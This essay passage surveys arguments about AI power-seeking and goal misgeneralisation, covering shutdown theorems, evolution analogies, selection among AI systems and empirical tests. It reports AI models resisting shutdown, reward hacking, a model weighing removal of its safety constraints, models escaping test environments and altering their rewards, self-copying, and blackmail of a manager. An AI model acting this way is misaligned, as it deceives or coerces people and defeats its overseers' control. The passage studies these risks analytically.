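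Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove something like this in 2021. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains their model and then criticises it. An agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. Later rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The power of a state *s* is

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

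*V*\*(*s*) is the total discounted reward an agent starting in *s* would get by acting as well as possible. *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, which Turner and colleagues subtract because power concerns only the future. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

They then ask what is true for most reward functions. Suppose an agent can shut down for good, or stay on and settle in either room A or room B. The three endings have rewards of 3, 2 and 1, in an unknown order. Shutting down gets the highest reward in two of the six possible arrangements, and one of the rooms gets it in the other four, so two-thirds of the arrangements favour staying on. With 99 rooms, 99 per cent of them would.

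The theorems extend this counting to much more complicated environments. If the futures available from one state include a copy of those available from another, perhaps with the states relabelled, the first state has at least as much power under most arrangements of the rewards. Under a further condition about which states the agent can reach, moving to the first state also tends to be optimal. Shutdown normally leaves the agent only one future, so optimal agents tend to avoid it.

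The results rest on the strong assumptions that the agent acts optimally, that it maximises a discounted sum of rewards, that shutdown is a single state it can't leave, and that all arrangements of the rewards count equally. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they haven't proved it.

### What the theorems leave out

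Thorstad distinguishes three claims that people often conflate: that power would help agents with many different goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He says that more money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe works only if the agents have no scruples strong enough to stop them.

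Thorstad objects that the results from Turner and colleagues are about avoiding shutdown, whereas the argument for catastrophe needs agents that seek to disempower people. Power in Turner and colleagues' sense is just being well placed to get what you want, and an agent might want it in order to save the whales. A defender can reply that avoiding shutdown is bad enough, because we rely on being able to stop a system that goes wrong. A whale-saving robot that nobody can switch off is a problem even if it has no plans to rule us. Thorstad's objection works against the inference to catastrophe, but it is much weaker against the narrower claim about the coffee robot.

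His next objection is a bigger problem for the theorems. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. An agent that enters can never leave, but it can do many different things there, such as counting sheep. In the small example, if Dreamland had three endings and the rooms outside had two, Dreamland would be best under three-fifths of the arrangements. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would go to Dreamland, which implies that engineers could make AI safe just by adding more harmless states.

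If that seems silly, it is because we expect an intelligent agent to regard all the states in Dreamland as much the same. But then the number of states doesn't matter, so we also can't count the states outside shutdown to predict that agents will avoid it. A defender could say that real developers will give agents goals about the outside world, such as fetching coffee, which an agent can't achieve in Dreamland. I think most people would find this convincing, but it replaces an argument about most possible goals with one about the goals developers are likely to choose.

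Thorstad also doubts that we can learn anything about a particular agent by counting arrangements, because an agent acts on its own values and not on rearrangements of them. For example, he would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, so most rearrangements of his values would favour a crime, but it doesn't follow that he is lucky not to be a criminal. His upbringing made him far more likely to have some values than others, and training may do the same for AI.

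In defence of the argument, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) argued that, under simplifying assumptions, an agent that has learned some goal compatible with its training rewards would still be likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This takes training into account, though the assumptions still have to be true of real training. Thorstad himself describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, when there were plenty of keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Its goal wasn't the one its developers wanted, but it was close to that goal rather than a random rearrangement of it.

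Thorstad thinks current language models understand instructions too well for the wilder examples to be plausible. Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours to run more trials. When Thorstad proposed this to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, it refused for sensible moral reasons. This counts against the picture of a machine that can only take orders literally, but it is weak evidence about what a system would do. A model can give the right answer in conversation and still behave differently when it has a job to finish and access to real computers.

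### Gallow and Tarsney on power by default

Some philosophers have tried to test instrumental convergence without Turner's model of rewards. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow found that randomly chosen desires give agents some common tendencies, including a preference for keeping their options open, but he didn't think power-seeking was one of them. According to Thorstad, Gallow argues that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, because it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

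Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He describes an agent's future as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in various outcomes. At each point, the agent can bring about some set of lotteries, or probability distributions over the outcomes. The larger this set, the more power the agent has. To represent our ignorance about the agent's goals, he draws its utility function at random, favouring no outcome in advance.

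He proves that a random agent choosing between two positions is more likely than not to choose the one that offers every lottery the other does and some more. If the extra lotteries extend the set in every direction, as more money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose that position. Survival fits this pattern, given a little idealisation, because a dead agent has only one lottery left and a living agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing.

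Gallow had warned that a thesis like this can be made true by definition. If "power" means the ability to pursue your ends without giving anything up, then it is worth having. Tarsney replies that his results, though simple, also apply to choices that require a sacrifice. An agent that stands to gain power in every respect will accept some risk of a bad outcome to get it. How much risk depends on its utility function, so we still can't say whether it would resist its operators' attempts to switch it off.

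He also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one of them, and the other three are then equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves each of the others with a chance of 1/6. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one prefers the first position, because it is certain to get something it likes there and has only a 5/6 chance in the second. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second position, where its chance is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Which position gives an agent more power therefore depends on how many of the outcomes it would be happy with.

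Most real choices are like this, because getting one kind of power means giving up something else. Few people who want a quiet life, for example, would accept the job of president. Tarsney therefore thinks that we may learn little from instrumental convergence about agents in a world where nobody can hope for complete control. He thinks we learn more from it about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, since being able to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal.

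One agent's power does not always reduce another's. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering pizza, all so deferential that any of them could get whatever topping they asked for. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has lost anything. Agents come into conflict over power when they want different things and won't give way.

All these results assume that we don't know the agent's goals. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini observe that the goals that matter are the ones future systems will actually have, and that people and training will constrain those goals. They make the same objection to Gallow, whose doubts also assume random desires. I agree with them. The theorems give us a reason not to assume that an unknown goal will be safe, but anyone who wants a probability for a particular agent has to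 look at how its developers trained it.

### Would an intelligent system keep such a goal?

Other critics think a machine clever enough to be dangerous would be too clever to sacrifice everything for coffee. The usual answer is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that this answer uses "intelligence" in two senses. As Bales and colleagues describe their view, orthogonality may hold for intelligence as skill at finding means to an end. But an AI system would threaten humanity only if it were intelligent in a richer sense, which includes the ability to reflect on and change its goals. Such a system would seek rational and ethical coherence, so it might not keep an arbitrary goal. If they are right, no single sense of "intelligence" supports both the orthogonality claim and the claim that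 AI would threaten humanity.

Bales and colleagues reply that history contains people who threatened large parts of humanity without ever examining their own goals. To gain power, a system would have to be very good at things like persuasion, planning and making money, and it isn't obvious that any of these requires it to question its goals. The ability to reflect wouldn't guarantee a good result either, because a system may examine its goal and approve of it.

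In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Tegmark raises a related doubt about whether a system would keep its goal as it learned more. Our genes drive us to reproduce, but we understand this and use contraceptives. A machine told to get as many souls as possible into heaven might discover that there are no souls. Tegmark doesn't find this reassuring, since the system might also abandon a goal of protecting people.

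Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler (2025) dispute the idea that agents will protect their goals from change. Omohundro had argued that an agent that loves books would resist becoming one that burns them. Southan and colleagues reply with what they call the timing problem: an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take the means to any goal it has, because by then the goal is gone. The natural answer is that the agent decides beforehand, while it still loves books, so it can foresee what its future self would do to them and will count that against allowing the change. This works for an agent that judges every choice by its predicted results, but not for one that only has to avoid neglecting its current goals. In either case, the timing problem doesn't affect the argument about the coffee robot, because switching the robot off stops the coffee from arriving without changing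 the robot's goal.

Richard Loosemore objected directly to Omohundro's argument. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) discusses an AI that is told to make people happy and decides to put them all on dopamine drips. Its programmers protest that its reasoning has obviously gone wrong, and the story can continue only if the machine replies that it doesn't care. Loosemore argues that a superintelligent machine would know its reasoning is fallible, so it couldn't consistently treat its conclusions as beyond question. He thinks Omohundro's chess robot must have the same flaw, because only a machine that never doubted itself could be so single-minded.

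Defenders answer that the programmers' protest is excellent evidence of what they meant, but that it will change the machine's plan only if the machine's goal is to do what they meant, not if its goal is simply to produce a certain state of people's brains. Loosemore quotes Yudkowsky making this reply, that there is no ghost inside the machine to look over its code and interpret it kindly. Yudkowsky thought it a good idea to add code that checks with the programmers, but warned that the machine might rewire their brains so that they said yes. Loosemore asks why a machine instructed to check first would rewire anyone before it had checked. That is a fair question if the machine treats the instruction as a strict rule, but a machine that treats the programmers' approval as one more quantity to maximise would have a reason to tamper with that approval.

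The chess robot doesn't need to think itself infallible either. In the off-switch example, the agent was uncertain whether it would finish even with the switch disabled, but it disabled the switch because doing so raised its chance of finishing from 0.90 to 0.98.

Loosemore's other suggestion has held up better. He expected workable AI to rely on huge numbers of weak constraints acting together, as he thinks human brains do, rather than on one explicit goal written in logic. Today's language models are neural networks, which are much closer to his picture than to the logical machines he was criticizing, and a system that weighs many considerations at once is less likely to pursue one of them to an absurd extreme. But his example of such minds was the seven billion people then alive, and nearly all of them would resist being killed, though probably because of natural selection rather than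 because they reasoned that they couldn't achieve their goals if they were dead.

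## Comparisons with evolution

Natural selection favoured those of our ancestors who left the most descendants, yet many people now use contraception. People who worry about AI often take this as a warning that a system trained for one goal may come to pursue another. Another argument is that natural selection will act on AI systems themselves, so the systems that spread will be those best at preserving and copying themselves.

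Either argument could fail while the other holds. The contraception argument concerns what happens to one system during training, so it would matter even if there were only one AI. The argument about selection among AI systems requires a varied population, but it would matter even if developers could give their systems exactly the goals they wanted, because some might want a ruthless system and use it to beat their competitors.

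### Evolution as a training process

A neural network's behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. To train a network by gradient descent, developers score its output, calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the score, adjust the weights to improve it, and repeat this an enormous number of times. They end up with weights that scored well and whatever tendencies those weights produce, without having written a goal into the network.

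Natural selection also keeps what scores well. The score is inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of its genes that a creature leaves through its own offspring and those of relatives it has helped. The comparison matches the two processes like this:

| Human evolution | AI training |
|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent |
| Genes | Weights |
| Reproductive success | Score in training |
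| Ancestral environment | Training data and tasks |
| Modern world | Use after release |
| Desire for sweet food and sex | Whatever the system comes to pursue |
| Sweeteners and contraception | Results that nobody wanted |

Yudkowsky often uses the example of ice cream. Sugar, salt and fat were scarce for our ancestors, so those with a taste for them did better. Their descendants prefer ice cream, which didn't exist then and lacks the micronutrients that the ancestral diet reliably supplied. They will even eat it when a sweetener has replaced the sugar, though the taste for sugar evolved because sugar supplied calories.

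In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same point with sucralose, a sweetener that nobody could have predicted from watching our ancestors look for food. They expect the link between an AI's training and what it ends up caring about to be just as hard to predict. The book concludes that a superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and calls for a worldwide halt. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a hostile reply, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares support this thesis with an analogy rather than a theory that can be tested against data.

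### Soares and the sharp left turn

Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had already used the comparison in 2022 to predict that AI would take a "sharp left turn", in which its abilities suddenly extend to many new areas while the methods that had kept its goals in line stop working. In the human case, abilities that evolved on the savannah carried over to building rockets, but desires lost their tie to reproductive success.

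Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the human jump had a cause that AI training lacks. Other animals learn throughout their lives but pass on only their genes, whereas humans also use culture to pass on some of what they learn. Pope supposes that a brain makes two updates a second. That is about 1.2 billion updates over a 20-year generation, during which natural selection takes a single step. If only one ten-thousandth of the learning is passed on, culture still advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes.

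Nobody knows how to count a brain's updates, but even if Pope's figure were a hundred times too high, culture would still be far ahead of evolution. AI developers can't make a comparable gain by saving learning that is now wasted, because they already put most of their computing power into training one large model, instead of running millions of small ones and deleting what each has learned.

Pope compares evolution to a car company whose owners, "insane space clowns", fitted landmines as hubcaps. The company's cars explode, but other manufacturers can't learn anything about their own cars from that. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that if such a company had come to dominate the market, that would be worth knowing. Pope replied in the comments that when two cases look alike but have different causes, the outcome of one is not evidence about the other. His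 reply is close to Norton's view of analogy, and it seems right in this case because Pope has identified the cause and shown that it is missing from the other case.

He doesn't rule out very fast progress, since AI systems might speed up AI research or gather their own training data in areas where they are weak. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture and easier to study as it happens. Whether he is right depends on how strong these feedback loops are, which we can't measure from human prehistory.

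### One training run or two?

Pope also rejects the comparison as an account of goals, because ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs. The usual story suggests a single creature that behaves well in training and goes astray when its surroundings change, but ancestral humans never encountered ice cream, while a modern child learns in a world that contains it. She tastes it, her brain's reward system responds, and she wants more. If a company trained two models on different data, we wouldn't be surprised if they had different goals.

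The strength of this objection depends on what genes correspond to in machine learning. If they correspond to weights, as in the table, defenders of the comparison can reply that our genes have changed little since the Stone Age but now produce very different behaviour. But genes don't record what a person has learned, whereas weights record what a network has learned. Genes seem more like the set-up for a training run, including the rule for what counts as a reward. If so, Pope is right, and the human case shows only that the same reward rule can produce different desires in different surroundings.

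This is still useful to know, because a developer who reuses a reward rule on new tasks, or lets an agent keep learning after release, could be surprised in much the same way.

A summary of Pope's essay *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* gives another difference between evolution and AI training. Ancestral humans had no concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so natural selection couldn't make them want it directly. It could only favour desires for things that tended to go with it, such as sex and rich food. Human values appear throughout the training data of current AI models, so developers can reward a model for acting on concepts it has already learned.

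One reply to Pope is that people now understand genetic fitness very well and hardly anyone tries to maximise it, so a system can understand what its developers want without wanting it too. But biologists defined inclusive fitness only in the 1960s, long after human desires had formed, and nobody has since rewarded people for pursuing it. So we can't infer from the human case what happens when the trainer can reward a learner for caring about something the learner understands. Pope's point removes one reason to expect training to fail, though it doesn't establish that training will succeed.

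### MacAskill's objection and the replies

The philosopher William MacAskill reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and found its evolution analogy weak. Developers try to make systems that behave well in unfamiliar situations, whereas no one was trying to make humans who would keep pursuing genetic fitness in unfamiliar surroundings. Developers can observe a system in a wide range of settings, including ones chosen to provoke bad behaviour. They can partly inspect a mind and shape it in detail, whereas natural selection picks among random variants. They can also train against a desire for power or for copies of oneself, which natural selection strongly favours.

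The benefit of testing depends on how many unwanted goals the tests catch. Suppose that half of all training runs produce a system with a dangerous goal, and that the developers throw away any system that fails their tests and train another. (All these numbers are invented.) If the tests catch 90 per cent of the dangerous systems and pass all the others, then the chance that a released system is dangerous is

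0.05 / (0.50 + 0.05) = 9 per cent

If the tests catch only 20 per cent, the chance is 0.40 / (0.50 + 0.40), or 44 per cent. MacAskill and the book disagree mainly about this catch rate, and the example of human evolution gives no figure for it.

Some defenders of the analogy think the most important test, seeing how an AI assistant would behave if it could take over, is impossible to run. People's desires led to sweeteners and contraception only when technology gave them many more ways to satisfy those desires. An assistant that gained the power to take over would also have far more options than before. Testing it beforehand would be like trying to find out how someone would behave as emperor of the galaxy. He wouldn't believe the set-up, and you couldn't safely make it real. This is a good reason to expect tests to catch a smaller share of the goals that appear only when a system has great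 power. It doesn't apply to the many faults that appear in ordinary use.

Jeremy Gillen, who works on AI alignment, argues that MacAskill has misread the book. As he sees it, the comparison with evolution supports only a modest claim, that even in a single training run the link between what developers reward and what the system ends up preferring is complicated and poorly understood. It follows that alignment isn't a job for fools. The strong conclusion needs several further claims:

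- Some of the complications are hard to spot.
- Some are hard to fix.
- Some appear only after a system has learned and deliberated a great deal, reflected on itself and corrected itself, or built new AI systems.

MacAskill's points about testing and inspection therefore don't affect what the analogy is meant to show, but they are relevant to whether complications are hard to spot and fix. Gillen is right that an argument with several premises doesn't fail just because one analogy can't support its whole conclusion. But he notes that the chapter gives only brief support for the claim that complications are hard to spot, and none for the claim that they are hard to fix. Other readers doubted that the book distinguishes a single training run from the whole development process as carefully as Gillen does.

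Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares at MIRI, similarly denies that the case rests on evolution and restates it without the comparison. He argues that training for success tends to produce a mind with many internal tendencies that happen to balance out in training. Current AI systems, in his view, show signs of such conflicting tendencies, and developers' fixes seem to cover up the causes instead of removing them. For example, a model may obey its restrictions in English but ignore them when the user switches to Portuguese.

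The comparison with evolution mostly helps explain Bensinger's case, which would lose little support without it because the evidence comes from AI systems. That evidence also partly answers the complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, since people can check how a model behaves in Portuguese.

The human example proves that a process that selects for one result can produce minds that want something else. It also gives developers reason to look for trouble wherever what they reward could diverge from what they want once the system has new options. But it can't show how likely AI training is to produce such minds, because it is a single case and differs from AI training in several important ways, most of which favour the developers. Experiments on trained systems are a better guide to that probability. People can reject the analogy without thinking that AI is safe. MacAskill himself has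 put the risk of an AI takeover at between 1 and 10 per cent.

### Natural selection among AI systems

Natural selection doesn't need genes or even living things. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI systems will meet all three of the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection.

- **Variation.** Individuals differ. Companies, armies and private users will want different AI agents for different purposes.
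- **Inheritance.** Each generation tends to resemble the one before. Developers copy and modify earlier systems, and even when they train from scratch, they reuse designs and data.
- **Differential fitness.** Some variants spread faster than others. People copy the AI systems that sell well and drop the rest.

He gives web browsers as an example of selection outside biology. Internet Explorer lost its users to faster and safer rivals, and Microsoft replaced it with a browser based on the same technology as Google's Chrome.

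Hendrycks then argues that selection usually favours selfishness. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, because the mother is ready to mate again sooner without them. A gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear. He thinks an AI agent instructed not to get caught breaking the law would do better than one instructed never to break it, because the first agent has more options. Competition would push companies to use such agents and to supervise them less. Even if some developers build altruistic systems, others will build less altruistic ones that displace them. He says worldwide coordination could prevent this, but he doesn't expect it to come about by itself.

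Hendrycks uses "selfish" for any behaviour that helps a system to spread at others' expense, whether or not the system intends anything. He says that an AI that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless is often selfish in this sense. A spreadsheet that replaces a clerk would seem to qualify as well. It is easy to believe that successful AI systems will be selfish in this broad sense, but much more argument is needed to show that they will deceive their owners and resist removal.

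The bigger difficulty is that Lewontin's conditions don't settle which traits selection will favour. Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, which describes how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

change in average = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*) / *w̄*

Here *z* is how much of the trait a system has, *w* is the number of successors it leaves, and *w̄* is the average of *w*. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more successors, and negative if they leave fewer. The last term, in which E means the average, covers changes in the trait between a system and its successors (Δ*z*). If Lewontin's conditions hold, selection will happen, but the sign of the covariance depends on what people copy and what they discard. Developers who deliberately alter each new version also affect the last term, which could outweigh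 the first.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1 per cent of AI agents break rules when they can get away with it, and that this helps them leave 10 per cent more successors than other agents. The odds that an agent is a rule-breaker start at 1 to 99 and are multiplied by 1.1 in each generation, so rule-breakers are the majority after 49 generations. If developers catch and discard a fifth of the rule-breakers in each generation, the odds are instead multiplied by 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, and rule-breaking dies out. The proportion of rule-breakers stays constant when developers catch about 9 per cent of them. Hendrycks's conclusion follows if competition makes developers careless enough to catch a smaller share than this, and otherwise the opposite follows.

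A strain of rule-breaking AI that is better at hiding would change the result again. If developers catch only 5 per cent of that strain, it spreads while the strains they catch more often disappear.

### Dogs, cattle and AI

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich make the central objection to Hendrycks. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders often exclude dogs that attack people, and many breeds have become gentle and obedient as a result. In their view, Hendrycks uses the broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, but then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses which individuals reproduce.

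Boudry and Friederich treat a population as domesticated if humans control its reproduction. AI systems currently qualify, since people decided to build GPT-5. GPT-4 didn't produce it by competing in the wild and leaving slightly altered copies of itself. They add that AI development also differs from typical natural selection in other ways. Engineers borrow ideas from rival systems, so lines of descent mix, and they often make large planned changes instead of waiting for small random ones.

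*Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, Boudry's May 2026 essay in Quillette, makes this case to general readers. He thinks that Darwinian selection is a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, and that AI isn't close to undergoing it. Another version of the essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, makes the stronger claim that a desire for self-preservation or dominance must either be programmed directly or come from thousands of generations of blind selection. His evidence is that chess computers have become far stronger over the decades without becoming any harder to control.

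Chess computers are poor evidence for this, because they can't represent anyone's attempt to control them. The claim also leaves out two other possible sources of self-protective behaviour. An agent might resist shutdown because shutdown would stop it from finishing a task, as in the argument for instrumental convergence. Boudry finds that argument weak, but his paper with Friederich sets it aside without refuting it. Training might also produce such behaviour without anyone programming it, since language models learn from text written by people who lie and protect themselves.

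In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that a language model trained on such text shows only the appearance of deception. A moth with false eyes on its wings does not know it is deceiving anyone, but its genes spread if the trick works, whereas nothing about a model's future depends on whether it fools a user. This may be right about what counts as deception, but it matters less for safety, as Boudry partly concedes when he says that the appearance can be worrying enough. If an agent with access to a company's computers hides what it is doing from the administrator, that is a problem whether or not the agent benefits.

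The comparison with domestic animals shows that strong competition doesn't have to produce aggression if breeders select against it. So we can't infer directly from Lewontin's conditions that AI will be dangerous. But Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that the comparison doesn't show AI is safe either. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to be as lethal as possible.

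AI also differs from livestock in ways that make a breeder's job harder. The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, whose work Boudry was answering, object that farmers select animals for traits like milk and fur, which don't affect the farmer's ability to control them. Developers select AI systems for cognitive capacity, and we can control animals because we have more of it than they do. Boudry replies that being more capable doesn't give a system any reason to escape. That is true, but greater capability would make an escape more likely to succeed if the system had some other reason to attempt one.

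Breeders can also judge only what they can see. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) gives this as the main reason why even controlled breeding of AI could go wrong, since tests of outward behaviour may miss rare catastrophic failures. If a system passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, because a system with that rate would pass them all about 5 per cent of the time. With a million uses a day, that rate would mean 300 daily failures. Boudry answers that breeders selected dogs for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. But a fault in a widely used model is present in every copy, whereas a vicious dog can hurt only the people near it.

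Unlike a cow, an intelligent system might also work out which traits its breeders are selecting for and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich object that a system would need selfish motives before it had any reason to hide them, so deception can't explain where those motives came from. However, training might produce them by accident, as the argument from contraception suggests, and selection would then favour the systems that hid them best. Boudry and Friederich reply that this would have to continue over many generations without developers noticing and responding, and that nobody has given a good reason to expect that. A catastrophe caused by a single system that hid a dangerous goal from the start wouldn't require gradual selection, so it wouldn't be Darwinian.

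Boudry points out that dogs had thousands of independent breeders, who took them in many directions instead of towards one dominant type. AI systems are also shaped by many people. Anyone can modify a model whose weights are public, and some users will want one that keeps people clicking or gets past security filters. This variety makes it less likely that all AI systems will become dangerous in the same way. It offers less reassurance about the most dangerous systems, since one criminal with a suitable model can do a lot of damage.

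### If AI systems went feral

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems competing and reproducing without human supervision would be very dangerous. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) calls this an ecosystem scenario, as opposed to a breeder scenario. This kind of competition has happened on a small scale in Tierra, a closed digital world where programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites appeared there, and then parasites of the parasites.

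The dispute is about how close current AI is to uncontrolled evolution. One candidate is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents produce altered versions of themselves and the successful ones produce more. According to Boudry, it is still a breeding programme, because people chose the coding tests that determine which agents succeed. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other machines and copied themselves there. They accept that these abilities didn't evolve, but think the abilities could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. For that to happen, the copies would also have to differ in ways that they passed on and that affected how well they spread.

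Evolution among self-copying AI systems would be hard to stop once it had begun. Attempts to delete them could spare the copies that are hardest to delete, which would then multiply, as resistant bacteria do when antibiotics kill the rest. Boudry accepts this and supports a ban on releasing such systems. But he expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AI helping to hunt down the rest. He also notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts.

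He admits one important exception, that humans drove many large animals to extinction. He thinks it doesn't apply because those animals were no match for human intelligence, whereas feral AI would face domesticated AI. That is reassuring only if the domesticated systems are about as capable as the feral ones and stay on our side. A commenter on his essay adds that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because their ancestors were bred to be tame. Feral AI might likewise start out fairly docile, though software can produce new generations much faster than dogs can.

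These disagreements would be easier to settle if people agreed on what to measure. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose assessing whether an AI agent and the software around it can evolve, as well as testing what the model can do. An assessor could check whether the system can copy itself without permission, whether its copies inherit changes, and whether the hardest copies to remove leave the most successors.

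## What tests and incidents show about the goals of real systems

Researchers can put an AI model in the same situation hundreds of times and count how often it behaves in a certain way, which they can't do with human evolution or Russell's hypothetical coffee robot. If the model resists shutdown in 30 of 100 runs, its propensity to resist in that set-up is about 30 per cent. A small change to the instructions may give a very different figure.

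Two of the comparisons lead to predictions that people can check against tests and incidents. If the comparison with evolution holds, training a system for one thing should sometimes give it tendencies nobody intended. If the comparison with the coffee robot holds, a system with a job to finish should sometimes work around people who interfere.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues took language models that normally behaved well and trained them further on the narrow task of writing computer code with security flaws without telling the user. The models then made hostile remarks and gave harmful advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The team called this emergent misalignment and later published the work in *Nature*. The flawed code alone didn't cause the effect, since it went away when the users in the training examples asked for flawed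 code for a good reason, such as a class on computer security.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misalignment as broad but uneven, meaning that a model's answers go wrong more on some questions than on others. The researchers could partly predict which questions these would be from the model's internal activity when it read them before the narrow training. They also found that the training changed this activity in similar ways for the narrow task and for unrelated questions. Varying the learning schedule produced no strong case of a model that learned the task equally well but behaved better elsewhere. The bad behaviour therefore seems to depend partly on tendencies that were already in the model.

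No company would deliberately train a product on Betley's examples, but something similar can happen by accident. Training that reinforces whatever scores well can also reinforce reward hacking, which means getting the score without doing the task as intended. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that models that had learned to reward hack in its production training also misbehaved in other ways.

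CyberScoop describes a case from that study in which Claude considered a deal that involved building a backdoor, a hidden way into a system. Claude wrote in its reasoning that declining "might mean missing an opportunity to remove my safety constraints", but it declined because the risk of being caught was too high. Like the agent in the off-switch example that complies only while monitoring is good, it gave a reason that wouldn't apply if nobody were watching.

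Anthropic's explanation was that Claude's training hadn't clearly marked reward hacking as acceptable, which confused the model's sense of right and wrong. It said future training wouldn't treat reward hacking as strictly unethical. This fits Betley's result with the security class, though it sounds perverse. Similarly, a child who knows that bluffing is part of poker can bluff without deciding that she is a liar.

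Anthropic later ran a more direct experiment, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026). It deliberately trained a model on 80 of its real training environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, the model then tried to escape its test environment, attacked internal systems and other companies' infrastructure, and altered its own reward function. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's released models had behaved nearly as badly.

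The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that the training was the cause. It doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect, because Anthropic chose the 80 environments for their faults. But such faults are fairly common. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month and found reward hacking, broken tasks or wrong settings in more than 10 per cent of the environments. Two months earlier it had undone three days of training on one model after seeing signs of reward hacking.

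These results support the modest version of the evolution argument, that developers can unintentionally get something other than what they reward. But they are much easier to foresee than a taste for sucralose. A model that earned rewards for cheating went on to cheat more widely and do more damage. Developers can look for such cheating and fix the tasks that cause it, whereas they can't learn where to look from the example of contraception.

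### The shutdown tests

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, had models work through maths problems. Partway through, a message told them that the next request for a problem would trigger a script to shut them down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Some models resisted, sometimes even when explicitly instructed not to interfere.

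The results varied widely between models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that most results for the twelve remaining models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that ambiguous instructions explain much of the resistance. The models had orders both to solve the problems and to allow the shutdown, and it wasn't clear which came first. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a critique from the UK AI Security Institute, makes a similar point. If someone tells a model to recommend one dessert and also tells it that another is better, nobody is alarmed when it wavers between them. The paper suggests that the shutdown test may have the same structure.

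Further tests could separate the possible explanations, because they predict different things.

| Explanation | The instructions say clearly that shutdown comes first | A harmless interruption replaces the shutdown | The shutdown comes after the task is finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear instructions | Resistance stops | Resistance continues | No resistance |
| A strong tendency to finish the task | Resistance may continue | Resistance continues | No resistance |
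| A tendency to preserve itself | Resistance may continue | Resistance stops | Resistance continues |

Resistance despite an explicit instruction suggests that ambiguity doesn't fully explain the behavior. It doesn't show which of the other two explanations is right, and a model could have both tendencies. The second alone would be enough to support the coffee robot argument.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* also separates three claims that people might base on such tests. The first is that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, the second is that some future ones will too unless developers do a lot to prevent it, and the third is that they will resist even when resisting would lead to an existential catastrophe. Palisade's results bear directly only on the first. A model that carries on with its maths may have learned to finish its work, but it hasn't been tested in a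 situation where finishing would let people die.

### Blackmail, and what a clean record is worth

In the best-known scenario from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a model working as an email assistant learns from the messages that a manager is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes threatened to expose the affair.

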